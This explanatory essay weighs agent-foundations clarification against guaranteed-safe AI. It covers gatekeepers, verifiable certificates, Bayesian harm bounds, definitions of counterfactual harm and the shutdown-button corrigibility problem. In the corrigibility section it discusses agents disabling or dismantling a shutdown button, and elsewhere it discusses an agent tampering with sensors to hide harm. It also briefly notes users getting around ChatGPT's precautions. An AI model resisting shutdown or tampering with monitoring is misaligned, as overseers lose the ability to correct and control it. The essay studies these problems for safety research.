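# Conceptual clarification or guaranteed-safe AI projects: which should formal AI safety work do first?

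## What are the two priorities, and what does each ask for?

Formal AI safety work, a small part of AI safety research, states questions about the safety of AI systems mathematically and tries to answer them with definitions and proofs. Its practitioners disagree about what to do first. Some want to settle what words such as "agent", "harm" and "goal" mean before anyone tries to prove much about them. Others want to build working systems now, each with a mathematical guarantee that its effects stay within stated limits, and to refine the definitions when the work requires it.

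Most AI safety work relies on training and testing rather than formal methods. The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train a model further until people or other models rate its outputs as acceptable. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time staff do this "in some sense". Other teams try to provoke a finished model into dangerous behaviour, which the field calls red-teaming, and developers then fix the problems they find. Both methods rely on samples, so even if a model has behaved well in ten thousand conversations, somebody has to argue separately that the next one will resemble them.

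That separate argument can be weak. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without any intervention from its test driver. This is only weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The result also stops being reliable if driving conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. The problem is worse with language models, because users look for inputs that testers missed. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

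A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those no tester thought of, but nothing outside them. That leaves doubt about whether the real system behaves like the one in the proof, and whether the effects the proof rules out are the ones people care about. Advocates of clarification and advocates of demonstration would address this doubt differently, and so would spend money differently.

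### What a funder would be paying for

Conceptual clarification turns a vague notion into a definition precise enough to reason with. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to come to harm. Stating this rule mathematically requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and both are hard to give in general. It is hard to say, for instance, whether a surgeon harms a patient if her operation leaves him better off than no operation would have, but worse off than the best operation would have. Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, is similarly hard to define, because it is unclear exactly what it means for one system to allow another to correct it.

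Much of this work belongs to agent foundations, a research tradition that tries to make AI safe by developing a mathematical account of agents (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) and how they reason. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, is unusually frank in *Our research agenda* about what funding this work involves. It wants to turn the arguments that advanced AI threatens human survival into theorems. It also wants to find general properties that separate safe designs from dangerous ones, such as how strongly a system optimises, or whether it optimises only within a limited domain. The group describes this as a series of bets that these properties account for much of what makes a system safe, that mathematics is an efficient way to study them compared with experiments on existing models, and that the conclusions will apply to the AI systems society builds. Dovetail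 adds that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria". A definition succeeds when other researchers agree that it captures what matters.

A funder who backs clarification pays the salaries of a few mathematically trained people and receives definitions and theorems, including proofs that some hoped-for properties are impossible. The funder can't set a delivery date for these results. The route from there to a safer AI system is long. As Arb Research describe it, researchers first work out what agents are and what it means for them to be aligned with human purposes, then derive necessary conditions and impossibility results, and eventually use these to design systems that stay safe even when they reason about themselves.

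A demonstration project builds a working system with a safety guarantee in one domain, partly to show that this can be done. Such projects are part of guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that give an AI system a checkable, quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The funder pays for engineering teams and software, and expects a working system by a deadline.

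The running example in this debate is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59m and describes one of its projects, in which a team led from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. A guarantee requires this sort of work before anyone can prove anything. ARIA had earlier planned to award £18m to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. It has since cancelled the award.

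The programme also aimed to persuade. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the original plan was to show AI doing economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is a component that allows an action only if somebody has shown that it meets the specification. A theorem about agency could hardly build that consensus, but a demonstration such as a well-run supply chain would not clarify what agency means.

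Some formal work falls between the two priorities. For example, Arb Research lists researchers who try to prove that a safety procedure would work in the limit, given enough data, training time and network capacity. They take this approach because full formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification) may be too hard.

### How the two programmes arose, and who belongs to them

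Clarification is the older of the two priorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, set out its agent foundations agenda in 2014 and adopted the word "deconfusion" for its aim in 2018. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made their case for provably safe AI systems in 2023. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues grouped that proposal with several similar ones under the name "guaranteed safe AI". ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in the middle of that year and was due to end in late 2027. The programme had changed direction by 28 November 2025, when ARIA published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview in which Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI companies' general models had improved faster than he had expected. The programme's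 revised thesis followed in May 2026, with general tools for formal verification at its centre and cybersecurity as the first application. MIRI, meanwhile, has turned mainly to public communication.

Arb Research name ARIA, the Beneficial AI Foundation and LawZero among the organisations on the guaranteed-safe side, and Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The clarification side includes Dovetail, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. Kosoy is working towards a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI systems, and Wentworth studies how different minds could come to share the same concepts.

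Several people have worked on both priorities. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which brought AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists to study the foundations of intelligent behaviour. Joseph Halpern, who like Ammann co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, is one of the theorists whose definitions of causation and harm it draws on. Joar Skalse, who shares first authorship with Dalrymple, has published theory on the gap between the goal designers write down and the one they intend. For people like these, clarification and demonstration look more like two stages of one job, although somebody still has to decide how much of each to fund and when.

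### Three questions under one heading

Arguments about what to do first tend to confuse three questions. The first is which kind of work will have contributed more if AI turns out well. The second is whether either kind can succeed before the other has produced results. The third is where the next pound or researcher should go.

The work someone considers most valuable may not be the work they would fund or staff next. Somebody could believe that a correct definition of corrigibility would be worth more than any number of verified power-grid controllers, and still give the next pound to the controllers, because they could be ready in two years or because the few people able to work on the definition already have salaries. Somebody else could think that demonstrations will matter most in the end but will stall without better definitions, so the next researcher should work on definitions.

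There is surprisingly little open disagreement about which priority matters more in the end. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach is necessary, but they direct that argument mainly against reliance on testing, and they treat existing attempts to define harm and causation as material they can use. Dovetail describes its work as similar to provable safety but separate from it, and says only that it is not pursuing provable safety at present.

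Which should come first is more contentious, and the answer may well vary with the domain. A controller for a power grid needs limits on voltage and frequency, which engineers already have. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one can sometimes define harm for a particular context without a general theory of harm. That is harder for a general-purpose assistant that must never hurt anybody. Arb Research observe that guaranteed-safe AI avoids one famous unsolved problem, getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, but requires solving another, which they call ontology: the terms of the mathematical model have to pick out the right things in the world. This is a conceptual problem within an engineering programme. The dispute about order probably depends mainly on how much of this problem a project can avoid by choosing a modest domain.

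Some people in agent foundations hold a much stronger view about order, that AI development itself should wait for the mathematics. *We are confused about agency* is by a researcher in that field, who reports that colleagues usually give the title's claim as a reason for such a delay, and doubts that it is true. The researcher argues that we can already learn a good deal about agency from statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory, and puts about 65% on "confused" being the wrong word for the state of the subject. The remaining confusions, such as those about corrigibility, are narrower. The researcher still supports Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel in working directly on the general problem, because they are good at it and because the correct number of people on that path "is not zero". This is a judgement about how to allocate researchers, and one can accept it without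 taking a view on which work must come first.

Allocation depends partly on how many people each side already has, and the available figures are poor. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry on the website that accompanies Arb's review, estimates that 10 to 100 full-time equivalents work on guaranteed-safe AI. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and do not claim to be specialists, so the wide range is appropriate. Organisations devoted to agent foundations had about eight full-time staff in total in 2025, according to rough estimates, with five at Dovetail, two at Kosoy's group CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI had about ten people on such work before winding it down in 2024. The agent foundations figures leave out university departments and independent researchers, who may well outnumber these eight.

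Guaranteed-safe AI projects appear to receive far more money than conceptual clarification. ARIA's £59m, spread over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, comes to about £17m a year. If each of those eight agent foundations staff cost £200,000 a year, a generous assumption, their groups together would cost £1.6m a year, less than a tenth as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how neglected clarification is, because part of ARIA's money pays for theory. Ammann describes a strand of the programme whose researchers are working to a deadline to find a common mathematical language for describing software, physical processes and chance together, which is definitional work.

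These numbers are not enough to decide how to divide funding. If clarification is small because funders have overlooked it, one more good researcher would increase the dedicated staff by an eighth and could make a real difference. But it may be small because few people can do the work, or because few of its problems are ready to be solved, and then extra money would mostly go unspent. A demonstration project can readily use more money, since there is always another component to model or verify, but a funder has to ask whether AI companies will soon produce the same capability without help. Dalrymple said he stopped the £18m award because he had come to expect many of the capabilities it was meant to fund to arrive by default.

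## How would a guaranteed-safe system work?

Dalrymple and colleagues build a safety guarantee out of three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a certificate, a mathematical object that takes little computation to check and that, if valid, implies the safety claim. The claim is that if the world behaves as the model describes, the chance that the system violates the specification is at most some small number.

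For a power-grid controller, the world model might be a set of equations that link generation and demand to voltage and frequency, with probabilities for failures such as a line going down. The specification might require that the probability of the frequency leaving the range of 49.5 to 50.5 hertz be no more than one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this requirement in every situation the equations allow.

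Because the components are separate, different people can check them. A power engineer can criticise the equations without understanding neural networks, and a regulator can dispute the permitted frequencies without reading the proof. In ordinary training, however, assumptions about the world and judgements about what is acceptable are both implicit in the training data.

### Grades of assurance

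Few projects could have the ideal version of every component, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

For the world model, the lowest grade is no explicit model, only what the AI system has learned from its training data. The next is a simulator that is itself a trained neural network, which people can run but can't interpret. Above that is a machine-learning system that generates causal models and assigns probabilities to them. Researchers can test such a system by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. A stronger option is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and stronger still is a model proved to be a sound simplification of fundamental physics. The highest grade is a guarantee that holds in every possible world, so it doesn't depend on a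 particular model. Such a guarantee can probably cover only rather abstract properties, because very few facts about a real system such as a power grid hold in every possible world.

The options for the specification also range from weak to strong, and the weakest is to have no specification at all. At the next levels, people rate examples instead of writing a rule, or developers write rules in ordinary language and a model interprets them. The stronger options are formal statements that people can read and audit, covering one context at first and ideally everything people care about.

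The weakest forms of assurance a verifier can give are hand-picked test cases and automated searches for inputs that cause a failure. Statistical methods can do better by estimating the probability of failure. Some of these estimates are guaranteed to reach the correct value only with unlimited computation, while others have a known margin of error after a finite amount. The strongest forms are a guaranteed bound on the probability of failure and a full proof that the system meets its specification.

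A high grade on one component does not make up for a low grade on another. For example, even if a verifier proves a theorem about a black-box simulator, someone still has to find out how well the simulator matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede difficulties with all three components. A world model has to be accurate enough to predict what matters and simple enough to reason about, and nobody can be sure that it includes everything important. (Whether anyone can build adequate models for interesting domains is disputed.) Notions such as harm are hard to define formally. As of 2024, methods for verifying neural networks directly did not scale to the largest ones. Yoshua Bengio helped write the framework, but in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) he, Cohen and colleagues call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

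### Checking actions at run time

One way around the problem of scale is to use a gatekeeper to verify what the network does, instead of verifying the network itself. When ARIA (2024) launched Safeguarded AI, it planned to use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper for each application, such as electricity grids or clinical trials.

The AI system proposes an action and may supply a certificate with it. The gatekeeper uses the world model to work out what the action could lead to, given the current state of the world as far as sensors can measure it. The verifier then checks whether the probability of violating the specification stays below an agreed limit. If it does, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper blocks it and falls back on an action already known to be safe, such as closing a valve.

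This is easier than verifying the whole network in advance. Bengio and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system has an astronomical number of possible inputs, whereas verifying the safety of one answer to one question is more likely to be tractable. The gatekeeper's check also doesn't depend on why the network proposed the action, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

A gatekeeper has to respond in time and have a safe fallback. Closing a valve is often safe, but shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight is not. A careful design would also compare the world model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to the fallback when they diverge, because the premise of the guarantee has then probably failed.

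### A tank that might overflow

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows what a certificate is and what it can't do. A tank of liquid starts at level 4. It overflows at level 10, and the process stops safely if the tank empties (level 0). At each step, the level rises by 1 with probability 0.1 and falls by 1 with probability 0.9. These probabilities are the world model. The specification is that the probability of overflow must be at most 1 in 100,000.

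One could simulate the tank many times and count overflows, but overflows are so rare that this would take millions of runs and still give only an estimate. The alternative is to find a function of the level that works as a risk score. Take

V(x) = (1/9)^(10−x).

The score is 1 at the overflow level and shrinks by a factor of nine for each level below it. If the tank is at level x, the expected score after the next step is

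0.1 × V(x+1) + 0.9 × V(x−1) = (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9) × V(x) = (0.9 + 0.1) × V(x) = V(x).

So the score does not rise in expectation, whatever the level. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale. (Here the expected score stays exactly the same, but the argument would also work if it fell.)

The score starts at V(4) = (1/9)^6, and its expected value never exceeds that. If we freeze the process when the tank overflows, the score stays at 1 from then on, and in every other case it is at least 0. The expected score at any later time is therefore at least the probability that the tank has overflowed by then. So the probability of overflow is at most (1/9)^6, or 1 in 531,441, and the tank meets its specification.

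The bound is also very tight. The classical formula for this kind of random walk gives an exact probability of about 1 in 531,522.

Finding V took some knowledge of random walks, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic and a look at its value at level 10. Certificates are appealing for AI safety largely because of this difference. An AI system that nobody trusts can search for a certificate, because a short, simple program can check the result.

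A gatekeeper could use the same function. Suppose an AI controller can request one extra unit of liquid, and the gatekeeper blocks any request that would raise the risk of overflow above 1 in 10,000. It would allow the request at level 4, because V(5) is about 1 in 59,000, but block it at level 5, because V(6) is about 1 in 6,600.

Suppose the engineers estimated the probabilities in a dry season, and the level actually rises with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.7. The corresponding function is (3/7)^(10−x), and the same argument bounds the chance of overflow at (3/7)^6, or about 0.6%. This bound is also tight, since the exact figure is just under 0.6%. The chance of overflow is therefore more than 3,000 times the bound from the first proof and about 600 times the limit in the specification.

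The first proof was valid, and a computer would have accepted it. But the verifier had the wrong world model, and nothing in the proof could have revealed this. Under the true probabilities, the expected value of the original V grows by a factor of about 2.8 at each step, so a verifier with the right model would have rejected the proof. A certificate's guarantee is relative to a world model, and only observing the actual tank can provide evidence about whether that model is right.

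This problem can be partly solved with a certificate that covers a range of world models. The expected value of (3/7)^(10−x) does not increase when the probability of a rise is 0.3 or less, so an engineer who is sure only of that limit can prove a bound of 0.6%. If the real probability is 0.1, this bound is far too pessimistic, and it may not show that the tank meets its specification even though it does. If the real probability is 0.5, the chance of overflow is 40%, and neither certificate applies.

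### Certificates that a neural network learns

The tank's certificate was easy to find because the world model contained a single number. When the controller is a neural network and the state includes positions, speeds and random disturbances, people usually can't write down a suitable V by hand. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

The underlying idea dates to 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one can prove a system stable without solving its equations of motion, by finding a quantity that decreases along every possible path. Energy is such a quantity for a pendulum with friction. Engineers call it a Lyapunov function. The tank's V is a similar function for systems that involve chance, where the condition on how it changes has to hold only on average.

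Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to neural controllers in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. A reach-avoid guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a goal region without first entering an unsafe one, with no limit on how long it runs. In the tank, the goal would be level 0 and the unsafe region level 10. Žikelić and colleagues represent the certificate as a neural network, which they can use to verify an existing controller, adjust one that fails, or train one from scratch. They tested the method on three reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

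*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on systems that change continuously under random disturbance, uses a theorem of the same kind. If the certificate's value is at least β in the unsafe region, and the other conditions hold, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. For the tank, dividing V by its starting value gives a function that starts at 1 and reaches 9^6 at overflow, so β is 531,441. The paper also reports that existing neural controllers often fail to achieve a high probability of reaching the goal safely. Their developers then have to retrain them with little indication of what the controller should do differently.

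A neural network makes a better certificate than a simpler function because its graph can bend. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) finds that neural certificates give tighter bounds than straight-line ones, and that the bounds improve as the network gets more neurons. In the tank example, the function V(x) = x/10 is a valid certificate because the level tends to fall, but it shows only that the chance of overflow is at most 40%, and no other straight line does better.

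Training uses a finite sample of states, so it can't prove that the learned function satisfies its conditions in every state. That requires a separate proof that also covers the states between the samples. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this by passing whole boxes of states through the network at once and calculating bounds on the output for each box. The method gives a valid lower bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement, and the paper's examples include systems with neural controllers.

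*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) gave the method a larger test in chip design, using learned certificates to verify hardware. Model checking means determining whether every possible run of a design satisfies a requirement, such as that each request eventually gets a reply. It matters commercially because a bug in a finished chip is permanent, and the median custom chip design project spends 60% of its time on verification. Existing tools can take days to check a small circuit module, and sometimes they never finish.

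Giacobbe and colleagues first run the design at random, alongside a small state machine that tracks whether the run is on its way to violating the requirement. Any run that violates the requirement must pass through certain marked states of this machine infinitely often. They then train a neural network to output a number that falls every time the run passes through a marked state and never rises. Next they give the network and the design to a solver, a program that searches exhaustively for a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is a clock step, from any state, in which the number rises or fails to fall at a marked state. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network with that case included. If there is none, the requirement holds, because the number can't fall forever and so no run can pass through marked states infinitely often.

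They tested this on 194 standard problems. For any time limit below five hours, their prototype completed on average 60% more problems than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, the leading academic tools, and 11% more than the best commercial tool. It was also faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the problems.

This is good evidence that a neural network can guess proofs for a conventional program to check. It is weaker evidence for guaranteed-safe AI as a whole, because a chip comes with an unusually good world model. The design file describes exactly what the circuit does at each clock step, so apart from manufacturing faults there is no equivalent of the unnoticed change from 0.1 to 0.3. Giacobbe and colleagues also received the specification as part of the problem. Someone building a controller for a physical plant would have neither an exact model nor a ready-made specification.

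### Bounding harm across many world models

Bengio and colleagues address the tank's weakness with a system that considers many theories of how the world works instead of committing to one world model. It weighs the theories by how well they fit the data and bases its estimate of risk on the more alarming of the plausible ones.

They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, the result may be far too low, because the correct member may be in a pessimistic minority. If it instead adopts the highest estimate, the true risk can't exceed it. In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the committee needs a rule for which members to leave out.

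The rule uses Bayesian probability. Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i), which expresses how plausible it was before any data. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. After t observations, together written Z, theory i has the posterior probability P(i | Z). The rule then ranks the theories from most to least probable and applies a chosen cutoff α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the plausible set I_α if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α produces a larger, more cautious set.

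Let i* be the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. The main theorem is that if α < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times t and for every action and situation x,

P(harm | Z, i*, x) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(harm | Z, i, x).

Under the theorem, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest estimate from any theory in the plausible set, so the gatekeeper can block an action whenever that estimate exceeds its limit. The theorem does not require observations to be independent, which is important because an agent's actions change what it later observes.

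The proof relies on the same kind of inequality as the tank. Bengio and colleagues show that 1/P(i* | Z), the inverse of the posterior probability of the truth, is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ × P(i*). Since α is smaller than this bound, the true theory then always stays in the plausible set, and the maximum over the set is at least the true theory's own estimate.

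Suppose an engineer considers two theories of the tank equally likely at first, one in which the level rises with probability 0.1 at each step and one in which that probability is 0.3. She accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, so α has to be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and she chooses 0.02. She then records 20 steps, of which 2 are rises. Bayes' rule gives the pessimistic theory a probability of about 9%, well above the cutoff, so it stays in the set and her bound on the overflow risk is 0.6%. Averaging the two theories would have given about 0.05%. After 40 steps with 4 rises, the pessimistic theory's probability is about 0.9%, so it drops out of the set and her bound falls to roughly 1 in 531,000.

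So the guarantee gets tighter with more data, unlike the fixed certificate. But the true theory has to be among those she considers. If the level actually rises with probability 0.5, both of her theories are wrong, the theorem does not apply, and no amount of data will bring her estimate up to the true 40%. The guarantee therefore still depends on a world model, although the model is now a collection of theories and is much more likely to include a correct one.

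A larger collection also has a drawback, which appeared in an experiment by Bengio and colleagues. In their game, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and tries to earn a high reward, but dies if the reward on any turn exceeds a threshold. This imitates a conflict between safety and something the user wants, such as profit. One of 1,024 possible rules determines the rewards, and the agent initially considers them all equally likely. The researchers compared several gatekeepers over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

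With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent died often. At middling values, the gatekeeper did about as well as one that averages over the theories. With 1,024 equally likely rules, the theorem provides some assurance only if α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the settings that let the agent get anything done. At larger values of α, the gatekeeper overestimated the danger more often than the theorem requires, but this was mostly due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

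The game also shows that risk can build up over a run even when the risk of each action is limited. One gatekeeper used the true probabilities, which would normally be unavailable, and with a limit of 10% per action the agent still died in many games. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying at some point in 25 turns is about 93%. A designer who wants a system to run for years has to set the limit per action extremely low or bound the risk over the whole run, as the tank's certificate does.

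Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. In the game, a computer can list all 1,024 theories, but nobody can list all plausible theories of a hospital or an economy. They hope to train neural networks to estimate the posterior probabilities and to search for the cautious theory. The theorem would then hold only as far as these estimates are accurate, and an agent that learns by trial and error might find actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. A complete theory of the data may also be too large to compute with, so they want bounds that need only a partial account, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

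Their approach demands less of the specification, because developers do not have to write down a definition of harm if they have some process that generates information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work. One difficulty is that the harm variable might track actual harm in one theory and what the sensors record as harm in another. While the sensors work, the two theories predict the same observations, so data can't favour the right one. If an agent then tampers with the sensors, for example by jamming the tank's overflow alarm, the evidence will favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the sensors first fail. If the correct theory counts tampering itself as a harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt.

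## What does conceptual clarification produce?

A verifier can check an action only against a rule that somebody has written, and choosing the rule can be harder than proving anything about it. Suppose a power grid serves two districts, X and Y. If the controller does nothing, X has a 5% chance of a blackout this month and Y has none. The AI system proposes rerouting some power, which would change the chances to 1% for X and 2% for Y. The total risk falls from 5% to 3%, but Y's risk rises by 2 percentage points.

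One engineer writes a specification that caps the total risk at 4%, and the gatekeeper allows the action. The gatekeeper could not fall back on doing nothing, because that would breach the cap. Another engineer writes a specification that forbids adding more than 1 point to any district's risk, and the gatekeeper blocks the action. Both proofs are correct, and each takes one line of arithmetic. More proofs about the grid would not help the engineers choose between the specifications, because they disagree about whether it is acceptable to harm Y a little to spare X a lot. They need a definition of harm, or at least a precise account of where they disagree.

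### Harm

In everyday terms, to harm people is to make them worse off. Philosophers usually say that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two standard counterexamples. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on this account it did him no harm. In the other, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him.

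Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed what they call the first formal definition. It uses a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, from which one can calculate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. They compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, and harm is the utility lost:

harm = max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)).

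Richens and colleagues average over the possible outcomes of the default action, given what did happen, because nobody can be certain what it would have led to. In the golf clubs example, Robin suffers no harm if keeping the clubs is the default. A shop assistant who withheld clubs that Robin had paid for would harm him, because there the default is to hand them over. For cases like Batman's heart attack, they count only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome.

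The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but doctors prefer treatment 1. The definition explains this preference because, with no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated.

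Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any harm that an equal benefit offsets. To make the system more careful, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where the designer chooses λ to set how averse to harm the system is. In a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

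The two engineers can apply this definition to their disagreement. Suppose that rerouting never causes a blackout in X that would not have happened anyway. Rerouting then brings 4 points of benefit in X and 2 points of harm in Y, so its score relative to inaction is 2 − 2λ. The gatekeeper should allow it if λ is below 1 and block it if λ is above 1. The definition therefore reduces the disagreement to the value of λ, which somebody still has to choose. It also shows that the answer depends on whether rerouting causes any of the blackouts that remain in X. If it causes all of the remaining 1%, the harm is 3 points instead of 2, and the threshold for λ drops to two thirds. Outage statistics can't show whether it does, because nobody observes the same month both with and without rerouting.

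Another of their theorems is more worrying for ordinary machine learning. It applies to any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, including a model of human ratings. Under mild conditions, there is some change in the environment after which the objective favours needlessly harmful actions, meaning that another action offers at least as much expected utility with less harm. This holds even if developers retrain the system in the changed environment. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is.

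Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect, and use a broader account of causation. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below this default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused it instead of a better outcome. To test for causation, they change the action while holding chosen facts at their actual values. In Batman's case, they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He then lives if he has no heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

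They do not give a general method for choosing the default. An American waiter can expect a tip and is harmed by not getting one, but this may not be true of a waiter in much of Europe. The blackout example depends just as much on the default. If everyone can expect a month without blackouts, inaction causes 4 points of harm in X and rerouting causes 2 in Y, so rerouting is less harmful. But if blackouts are so common in X that people there expect them, inaction harms nobody, while rerouting still harms people in Y.

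In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) add a fairness penalty if the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. Suppose the districts are the same size and everyone can expect a month without blackouts. Rerouting puts Y 1 point above the average, but inaction puts X 2 points above it. The penalty would fall on inaction first, so it would not protect Y, and the second engineer would need another reason to object.

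Each camp can point to a case that the other has trouble with. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives. By that comparison, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived under treatment 2, and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that if harm is measured against a default of no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious objection to minimising harm alone, but it has less force against Richens and colleagues' actual rule, which would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ exceeded 3.

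Richens and colleagues reply with an example about a drowning soldier. His officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' test allows one to suppose that the officer swam out while holding fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. The rescue then succeeds, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although nothing he could have done would have saved him.

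A newer objection concerns rankings. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis and ranks the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). With no treatment, a sixth of patients die (1) and the rest keep the latent infection (4). Strong antibiotics leave half with an extensively drug-resistant form (2) and cure half with side effects (5). Weak antibiotics leave five sixths with a less resistant form (3) and cure a sixth without side effects (6). At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

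Sawant and Stensrud conclude that one should compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options. The circle arises because the comparison counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Richens and colleagues' penalised rule avoids the circle, since a system that follows it leaves the default only if average utility rises by at least λ times the harm. But it is natural to write rules that count people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, measures the share of people who lose from an action that is better on average. A gatekeeper that compared each proposal with current practice by counting how many people gain and lose could approve two changes in a row that together leave most people worse off. Comparing averages also has a drawback, because in the blackout example it favours rerouting whatever happens to Y.

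Researchers have thus moved from a slogan to several definitions, and they have begun to use these definitions despite their known defects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, uses counterfactual harm to bound how harmful an AI system believes its decisions to be, given its behaviour.

### Corrigibility

People want to be able to switch off an AI system that is doing something wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made this precise for an agent that maximises a utility function and has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should build any new agents to behave the same way. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

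These requirements are hard to combine. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. It then has a reason to disable the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 20, it has a reason to press the button itself. The obvious fix, which researchers call utility indifference, is to make shutdown worth exactly as much as finishing the task, in this case 10. The agent then has no reason to influence the button either way.

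But an exact tie is easily broken. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey points out that an AI system might gain slightly by using the button's hardware for something else. If dismantling the button makes the task worth 10.1, an indifferent agent dismantles it. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, lists further gaps. An indifferent agent need not maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, make sure it receives the right instructions, or avoid building agents that resist shutdown. MIRI called even this simple problem "wide-open" in *New paper* (2014), its announcement of the original work.

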